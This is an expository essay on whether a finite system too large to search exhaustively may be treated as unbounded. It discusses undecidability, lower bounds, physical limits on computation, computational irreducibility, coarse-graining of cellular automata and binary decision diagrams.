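# When practical intractability justifies treating a finite system as unbounded

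## What the question asks

A machine with 300 bits of memory can be in 2^300 different states, or about 2 × 10^90. If the machine is deterministic, each state leads to exactly one next state, so a table listing every state and its successor completely describes the machine's behavior. The table is finite, but nobody could write it down. The observable universe holds roughly 10^80 atoms, so even at one atom per row, there would be enough atoms for only about one row in twenty billion.

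A *finite system* has a fixed, finite number of possible states, and the set of those states is its *state space*. Chess is a finite system, and so is any program that runs on hardware with bounded memory. When a state space is too large for anyone ever to go through every state, people have long inferred that one may as well treat the system as unbounded. This inference is older than modern AI, though AI systems are now the case people argue over most. Some go further and call the system's behaviour unknowable. What the inference means depends on several terms that are easy to confuse.

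### Halting in a finite machine

An *algorithm* is a procedure that a machine can follow step by step until it reaches an answer. A class of questions is *undecidable* when no single algorithm answers every question in the class correctly, however long it runs. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Proofs that grew out of Alan Turing's work in the 1930s show that no algorithm can do this for all programs and inputs. If a perfect halting-tester existed, one could construct a program that runs the tester on itself and then does the opposite of what the tester predicts, so the prediction would be wrong.

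The theorem concerns programs with no limit on memory. Its proof fails when memory is limited, and there is a simple, correct way to determine whether the 300-bit machine will stop, which is to run it without interfering and count its steps. If it is still running after 2^300 steps, it must have repeated a state, because it has only 2^300 states. Since the machine is deterministic, it will then repeat the same steps forever. The counter needs only 301 bits. A comment under the forum post *Coping with Undecidability* applies the same reasoning to Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off by fixed rules, to show that the pattern on a board of n cells must start repeating within 2^n steps.

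This method always gives the right answer, but it may take 2^300 steps. A computer performing 10^18 steps a second would need about 2 × 10^72 seconds, while about 4 × 10^17 seconds have passed since the Big Bang.

A limit on time, like a limit on memory, makes the halting problem decidable. *What does "Undecidable" mean, anyway* gives the example of asking whether a program finishes within ten steps, which can be settled by simulating ten steps. Undecidability also never applies to a single question. For one program on one input, the answer is either yes or no, so either an algorithm that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is correct, and the difficulty is knowing which.

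### Cost, and proofs about cost

A question is *intractable* when an algorithm could answer it, but only by using more time or memory than anyone has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the field's conventional test, which counts a problem as feasibly decidable if the number of steps grows like a polynomial (such as n^2) in the length n of the written question. Exponential growth, such as 2^n, is the traditional mark of intractability. The number of steps in a *brute-force search*, which answers a question by going through every case, typically grows exponentially. The test uses the *worst case*, the hardest input of a given size, which may be unlike the inputs that people meet in practice.

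The convention is awkward for a single machine because it describes growth, and a single machine has a fixed size. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, mentions the obvious objection that an algorithm taking 1.00000001^n steps counts as exponential, while one taking n^10000 steps is polynomial. At n = 300, the "inefficient" exponential algorithm needs about one step, while the "efficient" polynomial one needs more than 10^24,000.

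Proving that a question takes a lot of resources to answer requires a *lower bound*, a proof that every method, including those not yet invented, needs at least a stated amount. Showing that all known methods are slow is not enough. Lower bounds are hard to prove. Mathematicians have not even shown that P differs from NP, that is, that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are slow to solve. Most known lower bounds describe how the required resources grow with the size of the input, and leave open the size at which a problem becomes impractical. Stockmeyer and Meyer (2002), in *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity of a Small Problem in Logic*, concede that in practice people want to solve only a finite part of a problem, for inputs up to some length. Their theorem concerns one problem at one fixed size, and to state it they first had to decide what difficulty means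 for a finite problem.

### The lookup table

Running time alone is not an adequate measure of a finite problem's difficulty. Stockmeyer and Meyer explain that a sufficiently large device can solve any finite problem in the time it takes to read the question, because its states can encode a table of all the answers. Each symbol of the question sends the device down one branch of the table, and the last symbol leads to the answer. For the 300-bit machine, such a device would read a starting state one bit at a time and report after 300 steps whether the machine ever halts from that state.

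The difficulty is now the size of the device, which in its plain form must store 2^300 answers. A measure of difficulty for finite problems therefore has to count the device's size as well as its speed. Stockmeyer and Meyer do this by counting gates, the circuit elements that combine two bits into one. *Towards Solving NP-Complete and Other Hard Problems Efficiently in Practice* (2026) takes a similar approach to problems over a fixed range of input sizes. Its program has constant size but comes with a stored "hint" that may be very large, and the paper analyzes both the running time and the size of the hint.

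The relevant size is that of the smallest device that will do the job, which can be far smaller than the table. If the 300-bit machine adds one to the number in its memory at each step and stops when every bit is 1, its table is as long as any other 300-bit machine's, but one sentence can describe what it does. Other tables can hardly be shortened. Claude Shannon showed in 1949, by counting circuits, that for large n some yes-or-no functions of n bits need close to 2^n/n gates. The number of states is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

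Aaronson applies the lookup table to the debate over whether a computer could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a program from a person by conversation. He assumes, generously, that two people never exchange more than 10^20 bits before one of them is satisfied that the other is conscious. A table could then list every possible conversation up to that length, with the reply a given person would make next. It would not fit into the observable universe, but it is finite, so a program with the same behaviour exists in the mathematical sense. Anyone who holds that no program could pass the test has to argue from the computational resources required, since computability theory does not rule such a program out.

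There are also finite things that we don't know how to produce. Calude, Jurgensen and Legg study statements that a single counterexample would refute, such as the conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. For each such statement, some finite set of test cases is enough to settle whether it is true. If the statement is false, a set containing one counterexample will do, and if it is true, any set will. But no algorithm can work out, for every statement of this kind, how large the set has to be, and Calude and colleagues describe a "vast difference" between finiteness and constructive finiteness. The table of the 300-bit machine is constructively finite, because we know how to produce it from the wiring and lack only the resources to do so.

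### Simulating, predicting, verifying

Talk of "understanding" or "working out" a system conflates three tasks. Simulating a system means stepping through its states in order. Predicting it means determining only one feature of a later state. Verifying it means establishing that a property holds throughout a run, or in every run from every starting state.

A process can be finite and still take far too long to finish in practice. Suppose a small machine has a 400-digit number N wired into it, and N is the product of two 200-digit primes. The machine tries 2, then 3, then 4, and stops at the first number that divides N.

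- Simulating the run to its end takes at least 10^199 divisions, which is hopeless.
- Verifying that the machine will stop before it reaches N itself is quick. The property holds exactly when N is not prime, and Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena published a polynomial-time test for primality in 2004. The test does not have to find a divisor.
- Predicting the number at which the machine stops means finding the smaller prime factor of N. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there are numbers of about 400 digits that, very probably, nobody could now factor with any available combination of equipment and algorithms.

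So a person can be certain that this machine stops early without being able to run it to the end or say where it will stop. Other machines can be easy to run but hard to prove general claims about. If every run ends within a thousand steps, simulating any one of them is trivial, but a claim about all runs covers 2^300 starting states and may be very hard to verify unless the machine has some structure to exploit.

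### Unknown, out of reach, unknowable

The factors of N are *unknown* in the sense that no one knows them now, but nothing shows that they cannot be found. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states that the slowness of present factoring methods does not entail a fundamental limit on knowledge, since further research may find a faster method.

A question is *out of reach* when some procedure would find its answer, but no feasible agent has the resources to carry that procedure out. This is a much stronger claim than that nobody has found the answer, and a long record of failures does not establish it. Showing that a question is out of reach requires a lower bound on the resources needed for problems of the size at issue, like the bound Stockmeyer and Meyer proved for a problem in logic.

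*Unknowable* is stronger still. It means that no agent of a stated kind can know the answer, whatever resources it has. The kind must be stated because knowing the answer can depend on what the agent is able to observe. Suppose that two different states of the 300-bit machine lead to the same next state. An agent who observed the earlier state knows which of the two it was. An agent who can observe the machine only from the next state onward can never learn this from it, because the machine no longer holds the information and more computing power cannot recover it.

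Even in pure mathematics, the ordinary use of "known" depends on how much computation a task takes. In 2011 the largest known prime was 2^43,112,609 − 1. Aaronson asks why nobody can break the record by announcing "the first prime larger than that". The phrase picks out exactly one number, the number is prime, and a program would certainly find it within a number of steps that we can bound in advance. The best explanation he can offer is that a fast algorithm writes out the digits of the record prime, while no one knows a provably fast algorithm for the next prime.

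### Two readings of "effectively unbounded"

People who call a finite system *effectively unbounded* may mean either of two things. On the weak reading, they plan on the assumption that no one will ever check all the cases, so an engineer who accepts this will not promise an exhaustive test. On the strong reading, they apply results proved for infinite systems, especially undecidability, to the finite one.

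The wording often falls between calling a problem undecidable and calling it intractable in practice. Robert Dewar, replying in a newsgroup to the point that bounds can make the halting problem decidable, wrote that a problem undecidable over infinite inputs is "typically practically unsolvable" if the only bound is available memory or disk space. He stopped short of saying that the theorem itself applies. A participant in the discussion of *Coping with Undecidability* called chess undecidable "for us", though not in the rigorous sense. Stockmeyer and Meyer list "practical undecidability" among the keywords of their paper, though the problem they treat is decidable.

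A letter that the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann in 1956, which Aaronson discusses at length, shows how far apart the readings are. Logicians already knew that no algorithm can determine, for every mathematical statement, whether a formal system such as standard set theory proves it. Gödel asked about proofs of at most n symbols. That version is decidable, since a computer could try all 2^n strings of n bits and check whether any is a valid proof. With n = 1000, the universe would have decayed into black holes and radiation long before the search ended. On the weak reading, this means only that nobody should wait for the search, while on the strong reading it means that the bounded problem is as hopeless as the unbounded one. Gödel did not draw the stronger conclusion. He observed that it was far from obvious how to rule out a much faster method, and that such a method would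 let machines take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions despite the undecidability theorem. Whether such a method exists is essentially the P versus NP question.

Finiteness can instead lead people to reject the unbounded question itself. The mathematician Doron Zeilberger, quoted in the same forum post, calls the halting problem meaningless as stated because it asks whether a program halts within N steps and tacitly lets N be any of infinitely many integers. Aaronson's reply, also quoted there, describes a program that lists every proof in set theory and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. He says the claim that this program never halts is perfectly meaningful and even makes a falsifiable prediction about an actual computer program.

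### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the inference runs as follows.

1. The system has too many cases for anyone to go through them all.
2. No other method of answering the question costs much less than going through them.
3. This limit holds for every agent whose knowledge matters.
4. So one may treat the system as if it had no bound.

People who use the argument tend to state its first and last lines. The first is arithmetic, and hardly anyone disputes it for a system of 300 bits or more.

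Those who hold that finite systems remain knowable mostly dispute line 2. In one of Aaronson's examples, a standard solving program is given a logical formula that encodes the question of whether 1,001 pigeons fit into 1,000 holes, one to a hole. The program tries placements for an exponential number of steps, while a person who counts the holes sees the answer immediately. Defenders of the inference reply that many systems offer no such insight. Some appeal to *computational irreducibility*, the claimed property of a process whose outcome cannot be found with much less work than running it. Line 2 may also be true of one question about a system but not of another, as the machine with the 400-digit number illustrates.

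The disagreement over line 3 is about which agents are relevant. They might be engineers with today's computers, any device that could exist in the physical universe, or an ideal reasoner with unlimited time, who would have no difficulty with the 300-bit machine.

Others dispute the step to line 4. Scientists who treat infinite size as an *idealisation*, a deliberately false assumption that simplifies reasoning, may adopt line 4 without relying on lines 2 and 3. Critics of the strong reading can grant all three premises and accept line 4 as advice about planning, but deny that it justifies applying any theorem about infinite systems to a finite one. They say this requires a further premise that whatever holds of infinite systems also holds of any finite system that one has good reason to treat as infinite.

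## The case for treating some finite systems as unbounded

Two arguments support the inference where it is most open to dispute. The first is that no physical device could go through all the cases of even a modest finite system, so the limit applies to every agent except an ideal reasoner with unlimited time. The second is that some processes have no shortcut, so the only way to learn the outcome is to go through the steps.

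### How much matter can compute

In *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination*, Bremermann (1962) proposed that no data-processing system, artificial or living, can process more than 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram of its mass. He derived this limit using only two physical constants, the speed of light and Planck's constant.

A machine has to represent information by some physical quantity, and Bremermann chooses energy. A machine of mass m has at most E = mc² of energy. For one gram this is 9 × 10^20 ergs, which he rounds up to 10^21. According to quantum theory, measuring energy for a time Δt leaves an uncertainty ΔE of at least h/Δt, so a measurement can distinguish at most n = E/ΔE portions of the machine's energy.

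The number of bits depends on how the machine divides up these portions. Suppose n = 8. A single component that holds from zero to eight portions has nine distinguishable levels, which represent log2(9), or about 3.2 bits. Two components that hold up to four portions each represent about 4.6 bits in total. Eight components that each hold one portion or none represent eight bits, which is the maximum. In general, the machine can handle at most n bits in the time Δt, and since n is at most EΔt/h, its rate is at most mc²/h. With h = 6.6 × 10^-27 erg-seconds, this is 1.5 × 10^47 bits per second for a gram, which Bremermann again rounds up.

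He called the result a conjecture and admitted that his argument did not cover every complication. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* starts instead from Margolus and Levitin's theorem that a system with average energy E above its lowest state needs at least h/4E to move to a new state that a measurement can reliably distinguish from the old one. For one gram, this allows about 5 × 10^47 operations per second, so the two approaches differ only by a small factor. Dividing the work among many processors does not raise the total, because each processor then has less energy and runs more slowly.

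Lloyd applies the theorem to the whole universe. The energy within the distance that light could have travelled since the Big Bang is roughly ρc² × (ct)³, where ρ is the density of matter and t is the age of the universe. Dividing by ħ, which is h/2π, gives the number of operations per second, and multiplying by t gives the total, ρc⁵t⁴/ħ. With a density of 10^-27 kilograms per cubic metre and an age of about 10^10 years, the universe can have performed about 10^120 operations on about 10^90 bits. Counting information in gravitational fields would raise the number of bits to about 10^120, though Lloyd warns that an accurate figure will require a quantum theory of gravity. By his deliberately high estimate, all human-made computers had performed about 10^31 operations in the two years before he wrote.

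Searching all the states of the 300-bit machine is close to the limit of what physics permits. Bremermann calculates that a computer as massive as the Earth could process about 10^93 bits in the age of the Earth, which is several hundred times the number of states of a 300-bit machine. By his own figures, then, a search through 2^300 possibilities is within his limit, although he believed it was not. A 310-bit machine would have too many states for that computer, and a 400-bit machine has 2.6 × 10^120 states, which exceeds Lloyd's total for the universe.

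Lloyd's total covers only the past, but Aaronson's *PHYS771 Lecture 20* gives a limit that includes the future. Because the universe's expansion is accelerating, a computer that spreads its memory too widely eventually loses contact with the distant parts, and no computation can ever use more than about 10^122 bits. Aaronson treats this limit as a variable and asks how the range of solvable problems grows with it. This avoids a conclusion he says someone might draw from a fixed limit, that we can solve only problems that take "constant time", which would make complexity theory trivial. Theorists can therefore accept a finite physical bound and still use methods designed for unbounded growth. Their results then describe a series of possible universes with ever larger limits, and applying them to the actual universe takes a further step.

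### Immense numbers in biology

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and living things build theirs almost entirely from 20 kinds. There are 20^200, or about 10^260, possible proteins with 200 amino acids. If every operation in Lloyd's total had produced a different one, only one in 10^140 would have been produced by now. A quantum computer could in principle search N possibilities in about √N steps using Grover's algorithm, but here √N is 10^130, which is still ten billion times Lloyd's total.

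The physicist Walter Elsasser called a number *immense* when its logarithm is a large number, and he set the threshold at around 10^100. He noted that physics relies on classes whose members are interchangeable. One electron is like another, so a physicist can repeat a measurement as often as the statistics require. A living cell has an immense number of possible molecular arrangements, and Elsasser concluded that no two cells ever share one. Nobody can collect a sample of cells in identical states or work through all the possible states. He therefore held that organisms obey physical law but show regularities that no one could derive from physics.

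Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist, based his argument on the number of possible proteins. The universe has had time to make only a tiny fraction of them, so the ones that exist are largely an accident of history. Kauffman later added the stronger claim that nobody can list in advance everything evolution might produce. One of his examples is the swim bladder, an organ that controls buoyancy and that, on his account, evolved from the lungs of early fish. He argues that no one who studied those lungs beforehand could have listed the swim bladder among the things they might become.

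However, a large number of cases makes only brute-force search impractical. Two hundred names have about 10^375 possible orders, far more than the number of possible proteins of 200 amino acids, yet a computer can alphabetize the names with fewer than 2,000 comparisons.

Bremermann drew the same lesson from his own limit. He expected that faster computers would not overcome the difficulties of pattern recognition and theorem proving, and he devoted the second half of his talk to better ways of searching. His main example was evolution, which has found working organisms even though just 10,000 genes with two variants each allow about 10^3000 combinations. A simple way to imitate evolution is to change one gene at a time and keep every improvement, but this search can get stuck. Suppose an organism's fitness is 1/2 when two genes are both off, 0 when only one is on, and 1 when both are on.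 If both start off, changing either gene alone lowers fitness, so the search never reaches the best combination.

Bremermann then tried to combine the results of separate searches, by analogy with sexual reproduction. His test problems came from linear programming, where the task is to minimize a linear function subject to linear constraints. With four variables or fewer, the method came close to the answer in seconds, but at eight variables it stalled. The simplex method could already solve such problems efficiently, so the obstacle was Bremermann's choice of method, not the number of possible solutions.

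Elsasser and Kauffman answer that a shortcut works only when a problem has structure to exploit. Sorting is fast because each comparison rules out a large share of the remaining orders. The members of Elsasser's classes differ in ways that matter, so what a biologist learns about one cell may not apply to the next. Kauffman argues that even a clever search needs a defined set of options and a defined measure of success, and that evolution keeps changing both.

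These replies no longer depend on the large numbers. A short program could list all 20^200 protein sequences given enough time, so anyone can specify the sequences in advance. Kauffman argues that nobody can list the uses organisms may find for them, and he could say the same of an organism with very few parts. Elsasser is in effect making a claim about how much one cell resembles another for a given purpose, which biologists would have to test for each purpose separately. The counts justify the weak reading, because no one will ever check every protein, but they are irrelevant to methods that don't check every case.

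### Processes without shortcuts

Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, trace Wolfram's argument to a conjecture he published in 1985. He proposed that for most physical systems that can be simulated step by step, there is no way to predict the outcome without tracing each step. He called this property computational irreducibility.

Wolfram's standard examples are the elementary cellular automata. Each consists of an endless row of black or white cells. At every step, each cell takes a new colour that depends only on its own present colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule assigns black or white to each of the eight, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules, which he numbered from 0 to 255.

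If the first row has a single black cell, the pattern can spread by one cell on each side at every step, and simulating n steps takes about n² cell updates. Some rules allow a much quicker method. Under rule 158, writing 1 for black and 0 for white, the second row after the start is 11101 and the fourth is 111011101. Every even-numbered row n consists of 1110 repeated n/2 times, followed by a final 1, so anyone can write down the millionth row without computing the rows before it. No one has found such a pattern for rules 30 and 110. Zwirn and Delahaye sort the rules by comparing how much computation simulation takes with how much any quicker method takes.

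| Examples of rules | Steps to simulate n rows | Steps to write row n directly |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 12, 36 | about n | a fixed number |
| 2, 6, 16 | about n | about n |
| 90, 158 | about n² | about n |
| 30, 110 | about n² | unknown |

Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science* (2002) gives a general reason to expect that some systems cannot be predicted by a shortcut. A universal system can emulate any other computing system, given the right starting state. If some device could systematically outrun a universal system, the universal system could emulate that device and so outrun itself, which is absurd.

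Wolfram's version of the argument does not account for the time emulation takes. If a universal system emulates other devices at a tenth of their speed, a device five times faster than the universal system creates no contradiction. Zwirn and Delahaye prove a rigorous version for Turing machines, the simple model computers that theorists use. Their proof relies on the time hierarchy theorem, by which machines given sufficiently more time can compute functions they could not compute before. It follows that no one can speed up a universal machine, across all its inputs, by more than a factor of about (log n)², where n is the input length.

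The theorem concerns all inputs together and leaves open whether any particular run has a shortcut. For example, a universal machine can compute the rows of rule 158 one after another, but someone who has noticed the pattern will finish much sooner. The theorem also does not apply to a machine with limited memory, because such a machine cannot emulate every other machine.

Wolfram goes further. He writes that many of the systems in his book are "no doubt computationally irreducible", and that for many common systems only something like an explicit simulation can determine the behaviour. He also argues that universality is common, although he says people before him thought it was rare outside specially constructed systems. Matthew Cook proved that one important system, rule 110, is universal. For most of the others, the evidence is that their behaviour looks complicated and that nobody has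 found a shortcut.

### What "irreducible" means exactly

Taken literally, irreducibility means that a program can reach the nth state only by passing through all the states before it. Zwirn and Delahaye find this too strict. A program might compute a slightly altered version of every state and correct only the last one. It would never pass through the original states, but it would save no work, so no one would call it a shortcut.

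They also reject definitions that treat each state in isolation. One such definition requires the shortest program that outputs the nth state to be longer than the shortest program that outputs n. An automaton that only adds a black cell to each end of a black stripe would qualify, although its states are easy to predict. Another definition uses a state's *logical depth*, the time that the shortest program takes to produce it. This fails for processes whose state is just a yes or no, since very short and fast programs can print either answer. A definition should instead depend on whether a single program can produce the right state for every n.

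Zwirn and Delahaye's final definition makes precise the idea of following approximately the same path. A process is irreducible if every program that computes its nth state, for all n, produces intermediate results that correspond, in order, to the earlier states. A fixed second program must be able to recover each state from its corresponding result in far fewer steps than the simulation spends on an average state. Zwirn and Delahaye prove that no program can reach the nth state of such a process faster than the simulation does.

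It is unclear whether any familiar process meets the definition. Zwirn and Delahaye leave open how much work a direct computation would take for their candidates among the elementary rules. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) makes parts of the definition more precise and mentions earlier work in which irreducibility seemed to depend on how the problem is represented. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) repeats the definition and still refers to "possible candidates".

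All of these definitions concern what happens as n grows without limit. Zwirn and Delahaye note that the fastest program for a single finite result just prints it. The same reasoning applies to a whole finite system. The 300-bit machine eventually enters a cycle, so with a table of its states, we can find the state after n steps by a division and a lookup, however large n is. So no finite system is irreducible in this asymptotic sense.

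Defenders of the argument can reasonably reply that influence in a cellular automaton travels at most one cell per step, so the middle of a row that extends N cells in each direction behaves exactly like the middle of an infinite row for N steps. If N is 10^30, nobody will ever see the difference. But the two systems match only in behaviour, and an asymptotic theorem doesn't establish how much computation the first 10^30 steps require. Someone who calls a finite system irreducible is either attributing a property of an infinite system to it, which is the strong reading, or making a claim about how much computation specific runs require. The second claim needs a lower bound at that system's own size.

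Recent defences of irreducibility have not closed this gap. In *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, Azadi (2025) sets out to prove that some questions about the future of every autonomous system are undecidable, and that this undecidability leads to irreducibility. Azadi calls a process irreducible if, for almost every input, the shortest program that turns the input into the output is at least as long as the number of steps the process takes, give or take a constant. But the process is itself a program that does this, and its length does not grow with the input. The definition therefore fits only processes that finish within some fixed number of steps on almost every input, which is the opposite of what Azadi intends.

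Several of Azadi's results merely restate the definition of irreducibility. For example, Azadi argues that no general algorithm can predict an irreducible system much faster than a simulation can, and that no fast formula exists, but supports both propositions only by appealing to the definition. The theorem linking undecidability to irreducibility goes further, but its proof has a gap. Azadi argues that a fast predictor would let someone recognise every case in which a property eventually holds. Ordinary simulation already does that, only more slowly. To contradict undecidability, one would also have to recognise every case in which the property never holds, and Azadi gives no way to do so.

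The theorem is false for some systems. One counterexample is a universal machine that idles for longer and longer between useful steps. A simulation can outrun it by skipping the idle periods, yet whether the machine ever halts remains undecidable. Azadi's inference from autonomy to universality also treats the environment as unlimited memory, and the article concedes that real systems have limited resources.

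*Exploring Collatz Dynamics with Human-LLM Collaboration* (2026) is more careful about what is proved. It studies the Collatz process, which halves a whole number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. Mathematicians suspect that every starting number eventually leads to 1. John Conway showed in 1972 that processes of this general type can simulate any Turing machine, so no algorithm answers such questions for the whole family. As the paper points out, this does not directly settle anything about the Collatz process itself. After 29 approaches to the problem failed, the paper suggests, only as a conjecture, that the process may be irreducible.

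Even so, the conjecture is too broad as worded. It states that no polynomial-time algorithm can determine from a starting number m whether the halvings outweigh the triplings within f(m) steps, where f is any computable function that grows more slowly than m. But if f(m) is the number of digits in m, a computer can run that many steps in polynomial time.

### Predicting less than everything

Scientists seldom need to know the colour of every cell in an automaton. In 2004 Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, asked whether an automaton could be irreducible in its details and still predictable in outline. They used *coarse-graining*, which replaces a detailed description with one that keeps only large-scale features. They published a fuller account in 2006.

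They divide the row into blocks of N cells and choose a *projection* P, which assigns a colour to each possible block. They then look for a new rule B that governs the blocks directly. If A is the original rule and a is any starting row, P and B must satisfy

P(A applied N times to a) = B applied once to P(a).

Israeli and Goldenfeld accept no approximations, so evolving the cells and then projecting must give exactly the same result as projecting and then evolving the blocks. If this holds for every starting row, it holds for any number of steps. Someone interested only in the blocks can then throw away the details at the start.

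Under rule 128, for example, a cell is black at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are black now. The cells can be grouped into blocks of two, with a block counted as black only if both its cells are. A cell is black after two steps only if it and the two cells on each side of it are black at the start. Both cells of a block are therefore black after two steps only if six cells in a row are black at the start, and these six cells make up the block and its two neighbouring blocks. So over every two steps, the blocks obey rule 128 too.

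As a check, take a run of nine black cells with white cells on both sides, starting in the second cell of a block. The run is written in blocks as 01 11 11 11 11.

- Projecting first gives four black blocks, and one step of rule 128 leaves the middle two.
- Evolving first removes a cell from each end of the run at every step. After two steps the same stretch reads 00 01 11 11 00, and projecting gives the same two black blocks.

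Other projections fail. Suppose a block counted as black whenever at least one of its cells was black. Then 01 11 10 and 11 11 11 would both appear as three black blocks, but after two steps the middle block would be white in the first case and black in the second. No rule for the blocks could produce both results.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a working projection for 240 of the 256 elementary rules, including some whose behaviour looks random. They failed with rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and with the versions of these that swap left and right or black and white. They suspect that more computing power would have helped, but they don't know. They could not search all the projections for larger blocks, since even blocks of four cells have 65,534 non-trivial projections onto two colours.

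Coarse-graining helps most when the blocks obey a simpler rule than the cells. Without a simpler rule, blocks of two cells halve both the length of the row and the number of steps, which cuts the work to about a quarter, but the blocks must still be simulated. Rule 146, for instance, produces patterns that look random, but it turns into rule 128 when its cells are grouped in threes and a block counts as black only if all three cells are black. This makes it easy to predict how its large black regions shrink. A small change in the discarded details can spread through the cells without limit, but it never changes the colour of a block. Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible, so it may not be an example of an irreducible system whose large-scale behaviour is predictable.

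Rule 110 is the only elementary rule that Israeli and Goldenfeld count as proven irreducible, under a loose definition that makes irreducibility equivalent to undecidability in the long run. They simplified it in two ways. With blocks of 12 cells, they eliminated 1,131 of the 4,096 possible block patterns without losing anything that matters in the long run, but the resulting rule was as complex as the original. They also found a projection that turns rule 110 into rule 0, which makes every cell white. The projection counts a block of five cells as black only when it reads 01010. Rule 110 can never produce that sequence, as one can confirm by trying all 128 rows of seven cells that might come before it, so every block is white from the first step onward. Israeli and Goldenfeld admit that this prediction is trivial.

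Israeli and Goldenfeld obtained a more informative result for a universal automaton with 14 colours, designed by Albert and Culik. Where the design left the rule unspecified, they let cells keep their colour. They then found a projection, using blocks of two cells, under which the blocks never change. This coarse description keeps three types of persistent structure and omits everything more complicated.

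Wolfram's view already allowed for such findings. *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (Israeli and Goldenfeld, 2006) credits him with observing that many irreducible systems contain pockets of reducibility. He called this "superficial reducibility" and held that it leaves the evolution as a whole as hard to predict as before. Israeli and Goldenfeld object that no one has clearly defined the difference between superficial and true reducibility. In rule 110, the share of block patterns that cannot occur after the first few steps rises steadily with block size. For blocks of 21 cells, a table that leaves out these patterns needs only about 3% of the original entries. Israeli and Goldenfeld would no longer call the reduction superficial if the share of impossible patterns approached 100% as the blocks grew, but they have not shown that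 it does. At each block size they tested, the saving is only a constant factor.

Sornette (2025), in *Mastering Uncertainty*, uses their work to argue much more broadly that irreducibility "is not absolute" and reflects our failure to identify the relevant variables. He points out that nobody can follow every molecule of air in a room, yet the air's pressure, volume and temperature obey the simple ideal gas law. The example shows that some questions about an intractable system have easy answers. But Sornette does not prove that suitable variables always exist, and neither do the experiments he cites, which left 16 rules unsolved and produced only a trivial prediction for rule 110.

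A coarse description may also leave out the feature someone needs. Rule 110 can carry out any computation through small moving patterns that collide and interact. Predicting how such a computation ends requires tracking these patterns, but the projection onto rule 0 discards them all. Israeli and Goldenfeld describe a combined automaton in which each cell holds a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128. The digits are easy to predict without the letters, but anyone who needs the letters still has to deal with rule 110 in full.

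## The case that a finite system remains knowable

People who object to treating a large finite system as unbounded accept that the number of cases is enormous but think little follows from it. They argue that the undecidability theorems do not apply to a machine with fixed memory, and that the number of cases is a poor guide to how hard a question is to answer.

### What the undecidability theorems assume

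In *Opinion 125*, an essay for the centenary of Turing's birth, Zeilberger (2012) calls Turing's model of a computer flawed because its tape never runs out. He would define a Turing machine as having "memory up to M", where M can stay symbolic but must be finite, and he would ask only whether the machine halts in fewer than N steps. With these limits, the question is decidable. When an interviewer asked him in June 2026 to pick one of his 195 Opinions for readers, he chose this one (Zeilberger, 2026).

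Zeilberger's complaint goes well beyond Turing machines. In *Opinion 155*, Zeilberger (2016) says that even "n + 1 = 1 + n for every n" has no meaning until someone proves it with n as a symbol. Drozd (2022), in *Feedback by Nicholas Drozd*, objected to Zeilberger's dismissal of the busy beaver problem, which asks how long a program of a given size can run if it eventually stops. Drozd argued that this problem requires no belief in infinite objects. The practical differences from ordinary calculus can also be small. Zeilberger gives the derivative of x² as 2x + h, where h is a tiny minimum distance, and lets users replace h with 0 in all applications.

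A person can accept both the idea of an infinite tape and Turing's theorem, yet deny that the theorem applies to actual computers, because none has such a tape. The blog post *the halting problem has nothing to do with computers* (2019) makes this argument. It rejects the reply that real computers have so many states that they might as well be infinite. It also considers the reply that someone could keep swapping in new disks, but the theorem would then concern a system made up of a computer, an immortal assistant, infinite matter and unlimited time. The post concedes, however, that the bounded question "seems hard" for actual programs, even if the theorem does not apply to them.

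Limiting a program's memory does not always make questions about it decidable. Suppose a program may use only as much memory as its input takes up. An algorithm can decide whether such a program halts on a given input by counting steps. But no algorithm can decide, for every such program, whether it accepts at least one input, because inputs can be any length. If inputs have a maximum length, this question becomes decidable, since a computer could try them all.

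### Three hundred bits in 599 nodes

The *parity* of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. A table listing the parity of every 300-bit string has 2^300 rows, as many as the 300-bit machine has states. A *binary decision diagram* can hold the same information in 599 nodes.

Such a diagram is a flow chart. Each node tests one bit, with one branch for 0 and another for 1, and every path ends at a box that contains the value of the function. In its most wasteful form, the chart is a tree with a separate path for every row of the table. Bryant's *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation* (1986) requires every path to test the bits in the same order and shrinks the chart by two rules. The first removes any node whose branches both lead to the same place, because its test makes no difference. The second merges nodes that test the same bit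 and whose matching branches lead to the same places.

For three bits, the full tree has seven nodes, four of which test the last bit. After 00 or 11, the number of 1s so far is even, so the answer is the last bit. After 01 or 10, the answer is the opposite of the last bit. The four nodes merge into two, which leaves five in all. With more bits, the same merging happens at every level, so one node tests the first bit and two nodes test each later bit, one for "even so far" and one for "odd so far". For 300 bits, this makes 1 + 2 × 299 = 599 nodes, plus the two boxes for the answers.

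Bryant gives a procedure for building diagrams without first drawing the full tree. It combines the diagrams of two functions into the diagram of, for example, their exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The work grows at most in proportion to the product of the two diagrams' sizes. For a given order of the bits, each function has only one fully reduced diagram, so two circuits compute the same function if and only if their fully reduced diagrams match.

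Suppose one circuit computes the parity of 300 bits by working from left to right, while another combines the bits in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. Building a diagram for each circuit takes 598 combinations altogether. Each combination involves at most 601 × 601 pairs of nodes, so the total is at most about 200 million pairs. A computer can do this quickly, and comparing the diagrams then proves that the circuits agree on all 2^300 inputs.

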